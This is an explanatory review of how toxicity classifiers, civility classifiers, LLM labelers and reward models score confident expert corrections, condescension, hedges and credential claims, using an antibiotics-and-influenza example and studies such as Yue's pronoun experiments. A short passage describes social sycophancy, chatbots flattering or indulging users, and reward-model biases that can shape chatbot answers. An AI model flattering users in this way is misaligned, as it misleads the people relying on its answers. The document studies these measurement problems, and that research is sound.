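# How toxicity and civility classifiers treat confident expert correction and appeals to credentials

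## What these systems score, and where tone can enter

Websites that publish readers' comments receive more than their staff can check, so many use software to sort them first. The software assigns each comment a number based on its text. Depending on its settings, the site then does nothing, warns the author, queues the comment for a moderator, or removes it. Companies that train chatbots run related software on the chatbot's answers and use the numbers to guide training. In both cases, the numbers come from a statistical model that learned to predict how people would judge a text.

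People judge how a text sounds as well as what it says, which could matter a good deal to experts who correct others. A confident correction is a reply that calls a claim false and gives the right answer without hedging, and it can easily come across as brusque. Experts often add a credential claim, a statement that the speaker, or someone cited, has training, office or experience that should add weight to the reply. Whether scoring software marks such replies down depends on the software and has to be tested.

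### Four kinds of system

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or abusive. The best known is Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Google's Jigsaw unit. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each comment a program sends it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores comments for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and a few other attributes. According to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), Jigsaw trained the model on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, the New York Times and similar places, and three to ten crowd workers labeled each comment.

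In Perspective's definition, "rude" and "disrespectful" describe manner, while "unreasonable" could describe either reasoning or attitude. The last clause is a prediction that other readers will leave the discussion. The definition doesn't consider whether the comment is true or whether believing it would harm someone. A courteous comment that recommends antibiotics for the flu falls outside it, though anyone who took the advice would risk side effects for no benefit. OpenAI's free moderation service has categories for harassment, hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and illicit acts, but none for rudeness. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* keeps Perspective's three adjectives for its "Toxic" category but drops the clause about leaving.

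Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers no help with migration and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. This is a large loss for researchers. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Fifty used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter language models' training data. Researchers chose it mostly because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and needed no text preparation. Its association with Google also helped, and once the standard benchmarks included it, studies that used another tool were hard to compare with the rest.

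A civility classifier scores qualities of manner, such as politeness or condescension, even in text that isn't abusive. The classic example comes from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). The researchers collected more than 10,000 requests between users of Wikipedia and between users of the question site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. A classifier then learned to tell the most polite quarter from the least polite quarter. On Wikipedia requests it was right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for a new group of human raters. It too gives new texts a score between 0 and 1.

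Later datasets include labels closer to the tone of a correction. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, by Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, crowd workers labeled about 44,000 comments, marking among other things whether each was dismissive, sarcastic, or condescending. Condescension here means treating the other person as ignorant, naive or inferior. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) instead applies the term to news passages that take a superior attitude to vulnerable groups, such as an appeal to well-off families to "adopt" poor ones. A classifier that detects such passages may well miss one commenter talking down to another.

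An LLM labeler is a large language model prompted to do the job of a toxicity or civility classifier, without needing training for the task. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tells the model that it is a careful content moderator, shows it a comment, and asks for one letter on a four-step scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The wording of the steps closely follows Perspective's definition of toxicity, but Yue shows that the model's errors differ from those of human raters. Some researchers had switched from Perspective to language models before the closure. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used a small language model on posts about immigration because a Perspective score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

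The fourth kind, the reward model, judges a chatbot's answers. It takes a question and an answer together and returns a single number, usually, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, through a small extra layer on top of a language model. Its training data are choices. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one on criteria such as clarity, relevance and accuracy, in the account of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). The standard method, which *WorldPM* (2025) sets out, turns scores into a probability of being chosen:

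P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The data include only which answer was chosen, so choices made for accuracy and choices made for pleasantness are recorded the same way.

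### From a score to a consequence

Anyone using a classifier has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged, rejected or counted as toxic. The manual for the Perspective plugin of Discourse, a maker of forum software, suggests about 0.85 for asking users whether they really want to post, and 0.9 for flagging a post to moderators. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, written for the comment sections of news sites, is stricter and by default rejects anything above 0.8. In research, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential test of language models, counts a text as toxic above 0.5, while *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9.

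*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every human rater found it harmless. At that score, the compliment counts as toxic under the *RealToxicityPrompts* rule. Coral's plugin would delete it, while Discourse's plugin would let it through without a warning.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that around 80% of users would judge the text toxic, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets scores the same way. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. Suppose that four in five comments with a score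 of 0.8 in that set are toxic. In the news comments that Yue studied, crowd raters called only 7.6% toxic. At that rate, a comment with the same score would have roughly a one in four chance of being toxic. This calculation makes the generous assumption that nothing else differs between the two sets, but *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also found that raters judged more comments benign than toxic even in the highest bands of Perspective's scores.

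Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised early on against automated moderation because the models made too many mistakes. It proposed using the scores to help human moderators, readers and authors. A plugin that rejects comments automatically goes against that advice.

Scores can affect a chatbot's training in two ways. A developer can run a toxicity classifier over a body of text and discard whatever scores above a threshold before training. A developer can also use a reward model, which needs no threshold, to score the chatbot's answers. An algorithm then shifts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Because training repeats this many times, small differences in score matter, and a bias in the reward model, such as scoring unhedged answers higher, can become a consistent pattern in the chatbot's answers.

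### One correction in six versions

Suppose someone comments on a news article that they have influenza and plan to get antibiotics to cure it, and that there are six possible replies, all medically correct.

| Version | Reply | Change from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Antibiotics do not cure influenza. It is a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | None |
| Hedged | I think antibiotics might not cure influenza. It is a virus, I believe, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | Content: a weaker claim |
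| Emphatic | No. Antibiotics do NOT cure influenza, full stop. It is a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | Manner only |
| With a credential claim | I am an infectious-disease physician. Antibiotics do not cure influenza. It is a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | Content: a new claim, about the speaker |
| Condescending | Oh dear. Antibiotics do not cure influenza. It is a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria, as most of us learned at school. | Manner, with a hint that the other person is ignorant |
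| Insulting | Antibiotics do not cure influenza, you idiot. It is a virus, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | Manner, and open abuse of the other person |

The hedged reply changes the medical content, because a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and this one expresses doubt where medicine has none. Adding that antibiotics do treat the bacterial pneumonia that sometimes follows influenza would instead make the correction more exact. The credential claim changes nothing about influenza, but it is a statement of fact and may be false. The emphatic, condescending and insulting replies all give the reader the same medical information as the plain one, though few people would object if a moderator took down the insulting reply.

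Under Perspective's definition, the insult is toxic and the plain reply is not. The condescending reply is harder to classify because it is mildly disrespectful, but it is unclear whether it would drive anyone out of a discussion.

### Where tone can enter

Tone can affect the outcome at four places: the written definition, the human labels, the words a model relies on, and the threshold.

Perspective's public definition of toxicity names tone outright, requiring that a comment be rude and also likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters went further and let them call a comment toxic on either ground alone, so rudeness was enough. When the purpose is to find harm, rudeness then serves as a tone proxy, a feature of manner used in place of a direct measure. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labeled 2,030 memes separately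 for uncivil tone and for intolerant content, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. The two usually went together, but 13% of the memes were rude without being intolerant and 6% were intolerant in civil language. If someone flagged the rude memes to catch the intolerant ones, three in ten flags would be wrong and one in six intolerant memes would be missed. The memes came from a benchmark for hateful content, so the share of wrong flags would probably be higher in an ordinary comment section, where hate is rarer.

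The labels also reflect the raters' own reactions. In the large collection of news comments that Yue uses, raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Each comment typically had four raters, and it counts as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. A rater would read "as most of us learned at school" without knowing what mistake had provoked it. The toxicity question also gives a rater who knows some medicine no way to record that the reply is correct.

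A model then learns to use whatever in the text predicts the labels, which may include harmless words. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), a study of arguments among programmers, found second-person pronouns in 71% of toxic comments and 36% of the others. A model that treats "you" as a warning sign will be right more often than chance, but it will also penalize polite people who address someone directly. The politeness ratings of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues cover phrases more relevant to corrections. On a scale where the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7, requests with phrases like "in fact" averaged −0.38 and requests that opened with "you" −0.30, while hedged requests averaged +0.14. The phrase "in fact" may not itself make a sentence rude, since people who write "In fact you did link" are often already annoyed,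 but a model trained on such ratings can learn to associate the phrase with rudeness either way.

The last step is applying a threshold, which can have a very large effect. Yue had the language model Qwen label 1.25 million comments. It flagged 57% of them when the threshold was set to catch every comment it considered more likely toxic than not, and 7.5% when the threshold was set to flag about as many as the crowd did. With the higher threshold, false positives, texts that a classifier flags although the human labels call them acceptable, fell from 54% of the acceptable comments to 6%, but the share of toxic comments caught also fell, from 92% to 28%. A high threshold can therefore leave a condescending correction in place even if it scores well above the plain version, while a low threshold may catch both.

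### Three questions to keep apart

Complaints that moderation software silences experts usually run three questions together.

One question is whether the software penalizes tone at all. It does if the condescending reply gets a worse score than the plain one. A toxicity or civility classifier that did this would be working as intended, since its makers set out to measure how something is said.

Another question is whether the software penalizes tone apart from harm. The six replies are not enough to test this because all of them are correct. The test also needs a harmful text in a pleasant voice, such as a friendly recommendation to ask for antibiotics at the first sign of flu. If the condescending correction scores worse than the friendly falsehood, the software is giving tone more weight than harm. That is acceptable for a site that wants only a politeness check, but it is harder to defend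 in a reward model, where a single number rates the whole answer.

Whether correct information is lost as a result depends on people and settings as well as scores. An author who gets a warning can delete "as most of us learned at school" and post the rest, so readers still get the correction. If the site rejects the comment, readers won't see the correction unless its author tries again or somebody else makes the same point. Correct information can also be lost when tone plays no part. Google Cloud scores a "Health" category, which covers medication and vaccination, and a site that blocked comments based on that score could remove even the plain reply about antibiotics.

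## What human raters label as condescending, dismissive or impolite

If raters tend to call confident corrections condescending, a classifier trained on their labels will do the same. The main condescension and politeness datasets don't mark which texts are corrections or which come from experts, so the evidence is indirect. It does show what raters object to in similar writing and how often they disagree.

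### How far raters agree about condescension

The Unhealthy Comment Corpus, by Price and colleagues, contains 44,355 comments of up to 250 characters each from the website of the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper. At least three crowd workers rated each comment, and up to five did if the first ones disagreed. The workers didn't see the article or the comment it answered, and they spent 12 or 13 seconds on each judgment. The final labels mark 7.5% of comments as having no place in a healthy conversation, 5.5% as condescending, and 3.1% as dismissive. Condescension was the most common of the six faults on the list.

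Raters often disagreed about it. Price and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount that random answers would produce:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. It was 0.36 for condescension and 0.31 for dismissiveness. If each rater calls 5.5% of comments condescending, the same share as in the final labels, an alpha of 0.36 means that when one rater calls a comment condescending, a second will agree only about 40% of the time. Price and colleagues point out that low agreement needn't mean careless work, since people can reasonably take the same comment in different ways. Still, the label a correction gets will depend a good deal on who reads it.

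Price and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model that many classifiers build on, to predict the labels. Its AUC for condescension was 0.78, which means that it scores a randomly chosen condescending comment above a randomly chosen other comment 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single rater, checked against the other raters of the same comments, reached 0.72. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because a rater could only answer yes or no, while the model could rank comments finely. The model predicts the majority's opinion, including any prejudice the majority has against corrections.

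The comments that receive these labels can be very different from expert correction. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021) reprints an example of each label. The condescending comment mocks a "pouting" activist who didn't get a trophy, and the dismissive one reads "You are certifiably a nut job with that comment." The researchers also used a sentiment tool that scores the words of a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Condescending comments averaged −0.04, which the tool treats as neutral, while hostile comments averaged −0.18. Negative words are therefore a poor guide to condescension, and a classifier has to rely on subtler features of phrasing.

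### Whether a correction can avoid the definition

In their questionnaire, Price and colleagues defined a condescending comment as one that generally assumes "an attitude of superiority" and implies that the other commenter is "ignorant, child-like, naive, or unintelligent". They added that such comments usually imply that nobody should take the other person seriously.

Taken literally, the part about ignorance covers almost any correction. Telling someone that antibiotics don't cure influenza implies that they didn't know it. But "child-like", "naive" and "unintelligent" describe a person, and "ignorant" can be read the same way. On that narrower reading, a correction is condescending only if it suggests something is wrong with the person as well as the claim.

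The emphatic reply from the running example ("No. Antibiotics do NOT cure influenza, full stop.") directs all its force at the claim. Like the plain reply, it should pass on the narrow reading and fail on the literal one. The condescending reply fails on both, because "as most of us learned at school" ranks the other person below most people, and "Oh dear" adds pity. A rater could reasonably pass or fail the credential claim, "I am an infectious-disease physician", because it asserts superior knowledge, but only of one subject.

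So a correction can fall outside the definition if raters read it narrowly. Price and colleagues didn't tell raters which reading to use. In trials they had found that longer, more exact definitions improved neither agreement nor quality, so they relied mainly on what raters already understood by the word.

In the questionnaire, a dismissive comment rejects or ridicules another comment "without good reason" or tries to push that comment's author out of the conversation. Whether a reason is good depends on the facts, but raters were told to ignore their own opinion of the substance and couldn't see the comment being answered. The plain reply about antibiotics gives its reason in the second sentence, which should make raters less likely to call it dismissive. They would be more likely to apply that label to a bare "No, that's wrong", even from the best-informed person in the discussion.

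During the trials, raters commonly mistook polite disagreement for dismissiveness. To address this, Price and colleagues made one in every seven comments a test, and some of these tests targeted that mistake. They dropped any rater who scored below 78% on the tests, along with all of that rater's earlier answers. The final questionnaire also includes a note that disagreement isn't necessarily dismissive. Without these precautions, a labeling project would probably collect more labels from raters who penalized comments simply for disagreeing.

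Raters mostly didn't think that comments they found condescending had to be removed. Among comments with at least one of the six faults, the "unhealthy" label correlated with hostility and antagonism, but very little with condescension or dismissiveness. Condescension also correlated only weakly with Perspective's toxicity score, so a toxicity classifier of that period would have left many condescending corrections unflagged. A site that removed comments for condescension would have removed many that the raters considered acceptable.

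### What raters and models miss without the conversation

Wang and Potts (2019) argue in *TalkDown* that condescension is often impossible to detect in an isolated sentence because it depends on who is speaking to whom. They say it occurs when the speaker presumes a higher status than the listener and the listener rejects that presumption. A remark that is friendly between friends can be condescending when a customer makes it to a store clerk. If this is right, it helps explain why credential claims are hard to judge. A physician who mentions their job when discussing influenza is claiming higher standing on that subject, and the remark may sound condescending to a reader who doesn't grant that standing and informative to one who does.

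Wang and Potts found about 66,000 Reddit replies that quote a passage from someone's comment and contain a word related to condescension. A reply can use such a word without accusing the quoted passage of condescension, so they had crowd workers check some of the examples. The workers labeled 65% of the 4,992 usable examples condescending. Their agreement was 0.59 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. That is well above the figure for the Globe and Mail comments, but these raters could read the accusation as well as the passage, which must have made the job easier. A person who is losing an argument also has a motive to complain about the other side's tone, and the dataset doesn't record who was right.

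Wang and Potts tested whether context matters by comparing models rather than human raters. One version of BERT was given only the quoted passage, while another was also given the preceding text from the same comment. They scored both on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the condescending passages without flagging ordinary ones. In a test with twenty ordinary passages for every condescending one, the extra text raised the score modestly, from 0.650 to 0.684. Random guessing scored 0.371.

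Neither model's input included the comment that the condescending one was answering. When the reply is a correction, that comment is the most important context because it contains the mistake.

### Patronizing language about vulnerable groups

The patronizing news passages mentioned earlier come from *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), an older dataset of 10,637 paragraphs from news stories that mention groups such as refugees, homeless people or poor families. Annotators marked 995 of the paragraphs as patronizing, a label that covers pity as well as an attitude of superiority. The label excludes openly offensive text because the superiority has to be disguised as kindness.

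Two of the dataset's categories could conceivably apply to experts, such as a public-health official writing about refugees. "Authority voice" covers advice to a group about its own situation, such as "Accepting their situation is the first step to having a normal life". "Presupposition" includes generalizations for which the writer offers no trustworthy source, such as a research study or a survey. Annotators found "authority voice" difficult, and agreement on it was the lowest of the seven categories.

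Later work has also studied only condescension toward vulnerable groups. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CPCLDetector*, added 103,000 user comments to a dataset for detecting such language in Chinese videos. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* used the English news paragraphs again in 2026. Its best model found half of the patronizing paragraphs, and 57% of the paragraphs it flagged were patronizing. Scores on this task, whether low like these or high, don't show how well classifiers handle condescending corrections.

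### Politeness in requests

The politeness ratings that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected are more useful here because they link raters' reactions to particular phrases. The table repeats the three averages already quoted, for hedges, "you" and "in fact", and adds others from Wikipedia editors' requests. A score of zero is average, and 25% of the requests in a random sample would fall in the most polite quarter.

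| Feature of the request | Example | Average politeness | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Nice work so far on your rewrite | +0.78 | 70% |
| Apology | Sorry to bother you | +0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | I suggest we start with | +0.14 | 28% |
| Opening with "you" | You've reverted yourself | −0.30 | 17% |
| Factuality marker | In fact you did link | −0.38 | 13% |
| Direct opening | So can you retrieve it or not? | −0.43 | 9% |

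Requests that contain a hedge are barely more likely than requests in general to be rated in the most polite quarter. Requests that show "deference", which in the example means praising the other person's work, get much higher politeness ratings. If the same held for corrections, an expert could sound polite by saying something kind about the other person, without expressing any doubt about the facts.

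This finding may not hold for corrections, because every text in the study is a two-sentence request that ends in a question mark. In "In fact you did link", the writer uses a fact to catch the other person out, whereas the purpose of a correction is to state the fact. Even among requests, the ratings don't carry over well from one site to another. A classifier trained on Wikipedia requests was right about 68% of Stack Exchange requests, compared with 78% for one trained on Stack Exchange.

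Raters also agreed mainly on the most and least polite requests. All five agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. A correction that is neither warm nor rude could easily fall in that middle range, where the label is close to arbitrary.

The study also compared politeness by status, a rough stand-in for expertise. On Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's site for programmers, question-askers with a high reputation were very slightly less polite than those with a low one (0.64 against 0.68 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1). The gap was larger between people who had asked a question (0.65) and others who commented on it (0.52). The commenters include the people who supply the answers, so they are probably a better guide to how experts write, although here too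 the researchers looked only at requests. Wikipedia editors also became less polite after winning election as administrators. Fresh human ratings of smaller samples pointed the same way as the classifier, so the pattern isn't just a product of the software. A site that applied one politeness threshold to everyone would flag somewhat more of what its knowledgeable members write.

### Negation and explanation in disagreements

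Research on conversational receptiveness comes closer to corrections, because its texts are disagreements. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. A writer can do this without conceding anything. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2024) updates the measure using 2,860 short messages, each written to someone with the opposing view on policing or on how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Raters who disagreed with the writer judged how receptive each message was, and the researchers used a statistical model to find which features of the wording predicted those judgments.

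Expressions of agreement and acknowledgment, such as "you are right" and "I understand", had by far the largest weights, at about +0.26 each. Hedges had a weight of +0.04. Weights were negative for negations such as "did not" (−0.071), limiting words such as "just" and "only" (−0.053), statements of disagreement (−0.023), and reasoning words such as "because" and "therefore" (−0.004).

Negations lower the score much more than reasoning words, which barely lower it. Writers also use negations more than five times as often, so their overall effect, weight multiplied by frequency, is nearly a hundred times as large. Yet a guide from Northwestern University, which draws on earlier research by Minson, advises people who want to seem receptive to limit "because" and "therefore" as well as negation. An expert who cut those reasoning words would lose part of the explanation and barely raise the score.

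Negation is harder to avoid, since a correction such as "Antibiotics do not cure influenza" depends on the word "not". Rephrasing it as "Antibiotics act only on bacteria, and influenza is a virus" removes the "not" but adds "only", which is one of the limiting words. Based on the weights, the writer would do better to keep the "not" and open with an acknowledgment, such as "I understand wanting something that works".

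These raters disagreed with one another too. When a rater picked the more receptive of two messages, the choice matched other people's ratings 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did equally well, at 60.7%. A model trained on the Stanford politeness requests reached only 54.8%, so politeness in requests is a poor guide to how people take disagreement. These results may not apply to factual correction, because the disagreements were about policing and campus policy, which are largely matters of opinion.

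Measures of sycophancy can count a gentle tone against a writer. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments that told someone they had behaved badly and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time. But they scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering or indulging its users, because those measures treat validation and indirectness as warning signs. In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated the quality of the rewrites 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and even readers who thought the person was in the wrong preferred them. The comments give moral advice rather than factual corrections, but the tone proxy would work the same way. Rewriting a brusque correction to be more tactful could improve its score on a civility classifier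 but make it do worse on a test for sycophancy.

### Factual checks and personal attacks

Moderators who accept a sharp tone may still worry that it starts fights. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) looked for early signs of personal attacks in 1,270 pairs of conversations between Wikipedia editors. Both conversations in a pair came from the same discussion page and began civilly, but one ended in a personal attack. Software grouped the comments by the kind of reply they tend to attract. One group, which the researchers named "factual check", contains statements like "The census is not talking about families here". These are about as close to a confident correction as anything in this research.

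Conversations that ended in an attack were more likely to open with a factual check, but the evidence is weak. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but not after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of features they had tested. Openings with "you" and direct questions were more firmly linked to later attacks, and those results remained significant after the correction. Hedged openings were more common in conversations that stayed civil, although the result for hedges counted from a word list was also not significant after the correction. Yeomans and colleagues found something similar on Wikipedia, where editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

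None of this shows that a blunt correction causes an attack. People may write bluntly because a dispute is already under way, and Zhang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take randomized experiments. The editor who opens the conversation is also often not the attacker. In 662 of the conversations that turned abusive, the attacker was the person who replied, and the openers wrote much like openers whose conversations stayed civil.

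Predictions from the first two comments were also poor. A model using both politeness features and comment types identified which conversation in a pair would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for Perspective's scores and 72% for human volunteers. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so in ordinary use most warnings would go to people in conversations that would stay civil, and some of the rest would go to the person about to be attacked.

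## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

Human labels show what annoys readers. To find out whether a classifier would score an expert's correction more favorably if it were phrased differently, researchers have to reword the correction without changing the facts and compare the scores.

### The missing direct test

An ideal experiment would start with several hundred false claims on varied subjects, each with a reply that an expert has checked. Writers would then produce versions of each reply that differ only in confidence, condescension or the presence of a credential claim, as in the six replies about antibiotics. They would also combine these features, since a credential claim may sound worse in a condescending reply than in a plain one. Several toxicity classifiers, civility classifiers and LLM labelers would score every version, with and without the false claim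 it answers. People would also have to label every version, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a high score for the condescending reply was a bias or an accurate measure of its tone.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though existing work covers parts of it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly gave texts a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", and checked that the swaps didn't change features such as length. One of its confident words, "obvious", would be a poor choice for a test of corrections because it also implies that the reader should have known.

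*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of corrections on the Chinese platform Weibo, has a suitable codebook for the human labels. Under it, a comment is toxic only if the commenter personally uses an insult, contempt, profanity, a threat or something similarly hostile. Civil disagreement and criticism are non-toxic. Condescending replies would still be hard to label because contempt counts as toxic.

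*Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (2023) used Perspective to score real Twitter messages that tagged posts as misinformation. But those messages had different authors, targets and topics, and any of these differences could raise a score. The nearest experimental evidence concerns two other features of corrections, which often address someone as "you" and repeat the claim they reject.

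### "You" as a sign of toxicity

Yue compared LLM labelers with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled all of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled a 5% sample. Perspective no longer accepts new users, so Yue used Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, in its place. The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that the crowd raters had labeled non-toxic. "You" includes related words such as "your" and "yourself".

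| Labeler | Comments with no "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater, checked against the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The increase also appeared among comments of similar length, which matters because longer comments are more likely to contain both "you" and rudeness. Haiku's rate also rose, from 8.3% to 42.9%, when Yue kept only comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or anything similar, so insults that the majority missed don't seem to explain the increase.

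People who write "you" are often disagreeing with someone, so Haiku might have flagged their comments for the disagreement rather than the word. To test this, Yue used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their", then had Haiku label the original and edited comments in one shuffled batch. The edit lowered the share of non-toxic comments that Haiku flagged by 4.8 percentage points for comments with one such word, 8.7 for two, 13.0 for three, and 12.0 for four or more. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies that had contained no "you" raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

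The rule sometimes produces ungrammatical text, such as "I bet them're wrong". As a check, Yue had Sonnet paraphrase about 1,500 harmless replies twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to preserve the tone. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of the others, so bad grammar is unlikely to explain the difference. The margin of error on the difference was under two points, which suggests that a direct test on corrections wouldn't need a huge sample.

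The pronouns explain only part of the gap in the table. Haiku's rate was 39 points higher for comments with four or more "you"s than for comments with none, and rewriting the pronouns removed 12 of those points. The other 27 presumably come from things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement or pointed questions. Disagreement is harder for an expert to remove than a "you", because correcting someone requires it.

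Some of the comments that Haiku passed only after the edit were plainly harmless, like "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Most were curt or rude, although no rater had called them toxic. One explains that the Conflict of Interest Act is a law and then asks, "Do you know what an Act is?" That is close to a condescending correction, and some readers would also have flagged it. People might also find the edited versions milder, since mocking someone to their face is arguably worse than mocking a third person, but Yue didn't have anyone rate those versions.

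### Other models and other forums

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, nearly three times the crowd's 7.6%, so some of its false positives reflect a low threshold. Yue therefore also compared Haiku, Sonnet and five open-weight models (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo-2, Granite and Llama) when each flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. All seven still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

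These ratios can make a small difference look large. With its threshold set to match the crowd, Qwen flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" only 4.0 percentage points more often than other non-toxic comments. The difference was 2.9 points for Detoxify, and 16.3 points for Haiku when every comment it classified as toxic was counted as flagged.

Older classifiers mostly reacted less to an added "you" than Haiku and Sonnet did. Yue tested seven, each at two thresholds. Adding "you" to harmless replies changed their flag rates by between −0.6 and +2.7 percentage points, compared with +4.8 for Haiku and +6.3 for Sonnet. Three of the seven barely reacted, but they had an advantage because they were trained at least partly on crowd labels for these same news comments. Older classifiers weren't all lenient, though. IMSyPP, which was trained on YouTube comments, flagged a third of all non-toxic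 comments at its usual setting, for reasons that had little to do with "you".

The bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. In these tests, Yue asked Haiku the same question that human labelers had answered, such as whether a comment was a personal attack. Haiku flagged acceptable comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than acceptable comments without it. The gap was largest on Wikipedia, even though the instructions there stated that disagreement and firm but civil language are not attacks.

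In conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku flagged acceptable turns about equally often with and without "you". Most acceptable turns in those conversations address the other party, so the word is less distinctive. The result from news comments may therefore not carry over to reward models, which score chatbot answers.

### Showing the model what the reply answers

Human raters seem to find a reply full of "you" less hostile when they can see the comment that prompted it. Other researchers had 9,903 of the replies relabeled by people who could see the earlier comment. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who saw each reply alone.

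Haiku flagged 31% of all replies when Yue included the earlier comment, up from 22% without it. It flagged 30% of the relabeled replies, about 25 times as many as the people who had the same context did.

Rewriting the pronouns helped less when both comments addressed someone. Haiku flagged 36% of these non-toxic replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. After Yue rewrote both comments, it still flagged 30% and 41%. Haiku seems to react to the back-and-forth of an argument as well as to the pronouns, although the experiment doesn't identify which part of the exchange matters.

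One possible cause is contrast with the earlier comment. Showing Haiku that comment raised its flag rate on toxic replies to civil comments from 65% to 73%, but hardly changed the rate on toxic replies to toxic comments (68% to 69%). If contrast affects milder replies in the same way, a brisk correction would look more toxic next to a politely worded falsehood than it does alone. The question also covered only the reply's toxicity, so it didn't call for Haiku to count accuracy in the reply's favor, even if Haiku recognized the falsehood.

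### When errors fall on one kind of comment

Every labeler makes mistakes. Whether they mislead a comparison depends on which comments they affect. Suppose that a labeler catches a share T of toxic comments and wrongly flags a share F of non-toxic ones, and that both shares are the same in two groups. If a share p of a group is toxic, then:

share flagged = F + (T − F) × p

Haiku's T was about 65% and its F about 19%, so a real difference of 10 points between the groups would show up as 4.6 points. If T and F are the same in both groups, the labeler's errors shrink a difference but can't create one. If F is higher in one group, however, the labels can show a difference where there is none.

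Yue proves a general version of this and gives an example with trends. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a discussion, from the opening comment to the sixth level of replies. A labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments at each level. It also wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic opening comments, and this rate rises by one percentage point with each level of replies. The labeler therefore flags 12.5% of opening comments (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%), and the share it flags rises by 0.9 points per level. Anyone relying on it would conclude that discussions become more toxic as they go on, when only the rate of wrongly flagged comments has risen.

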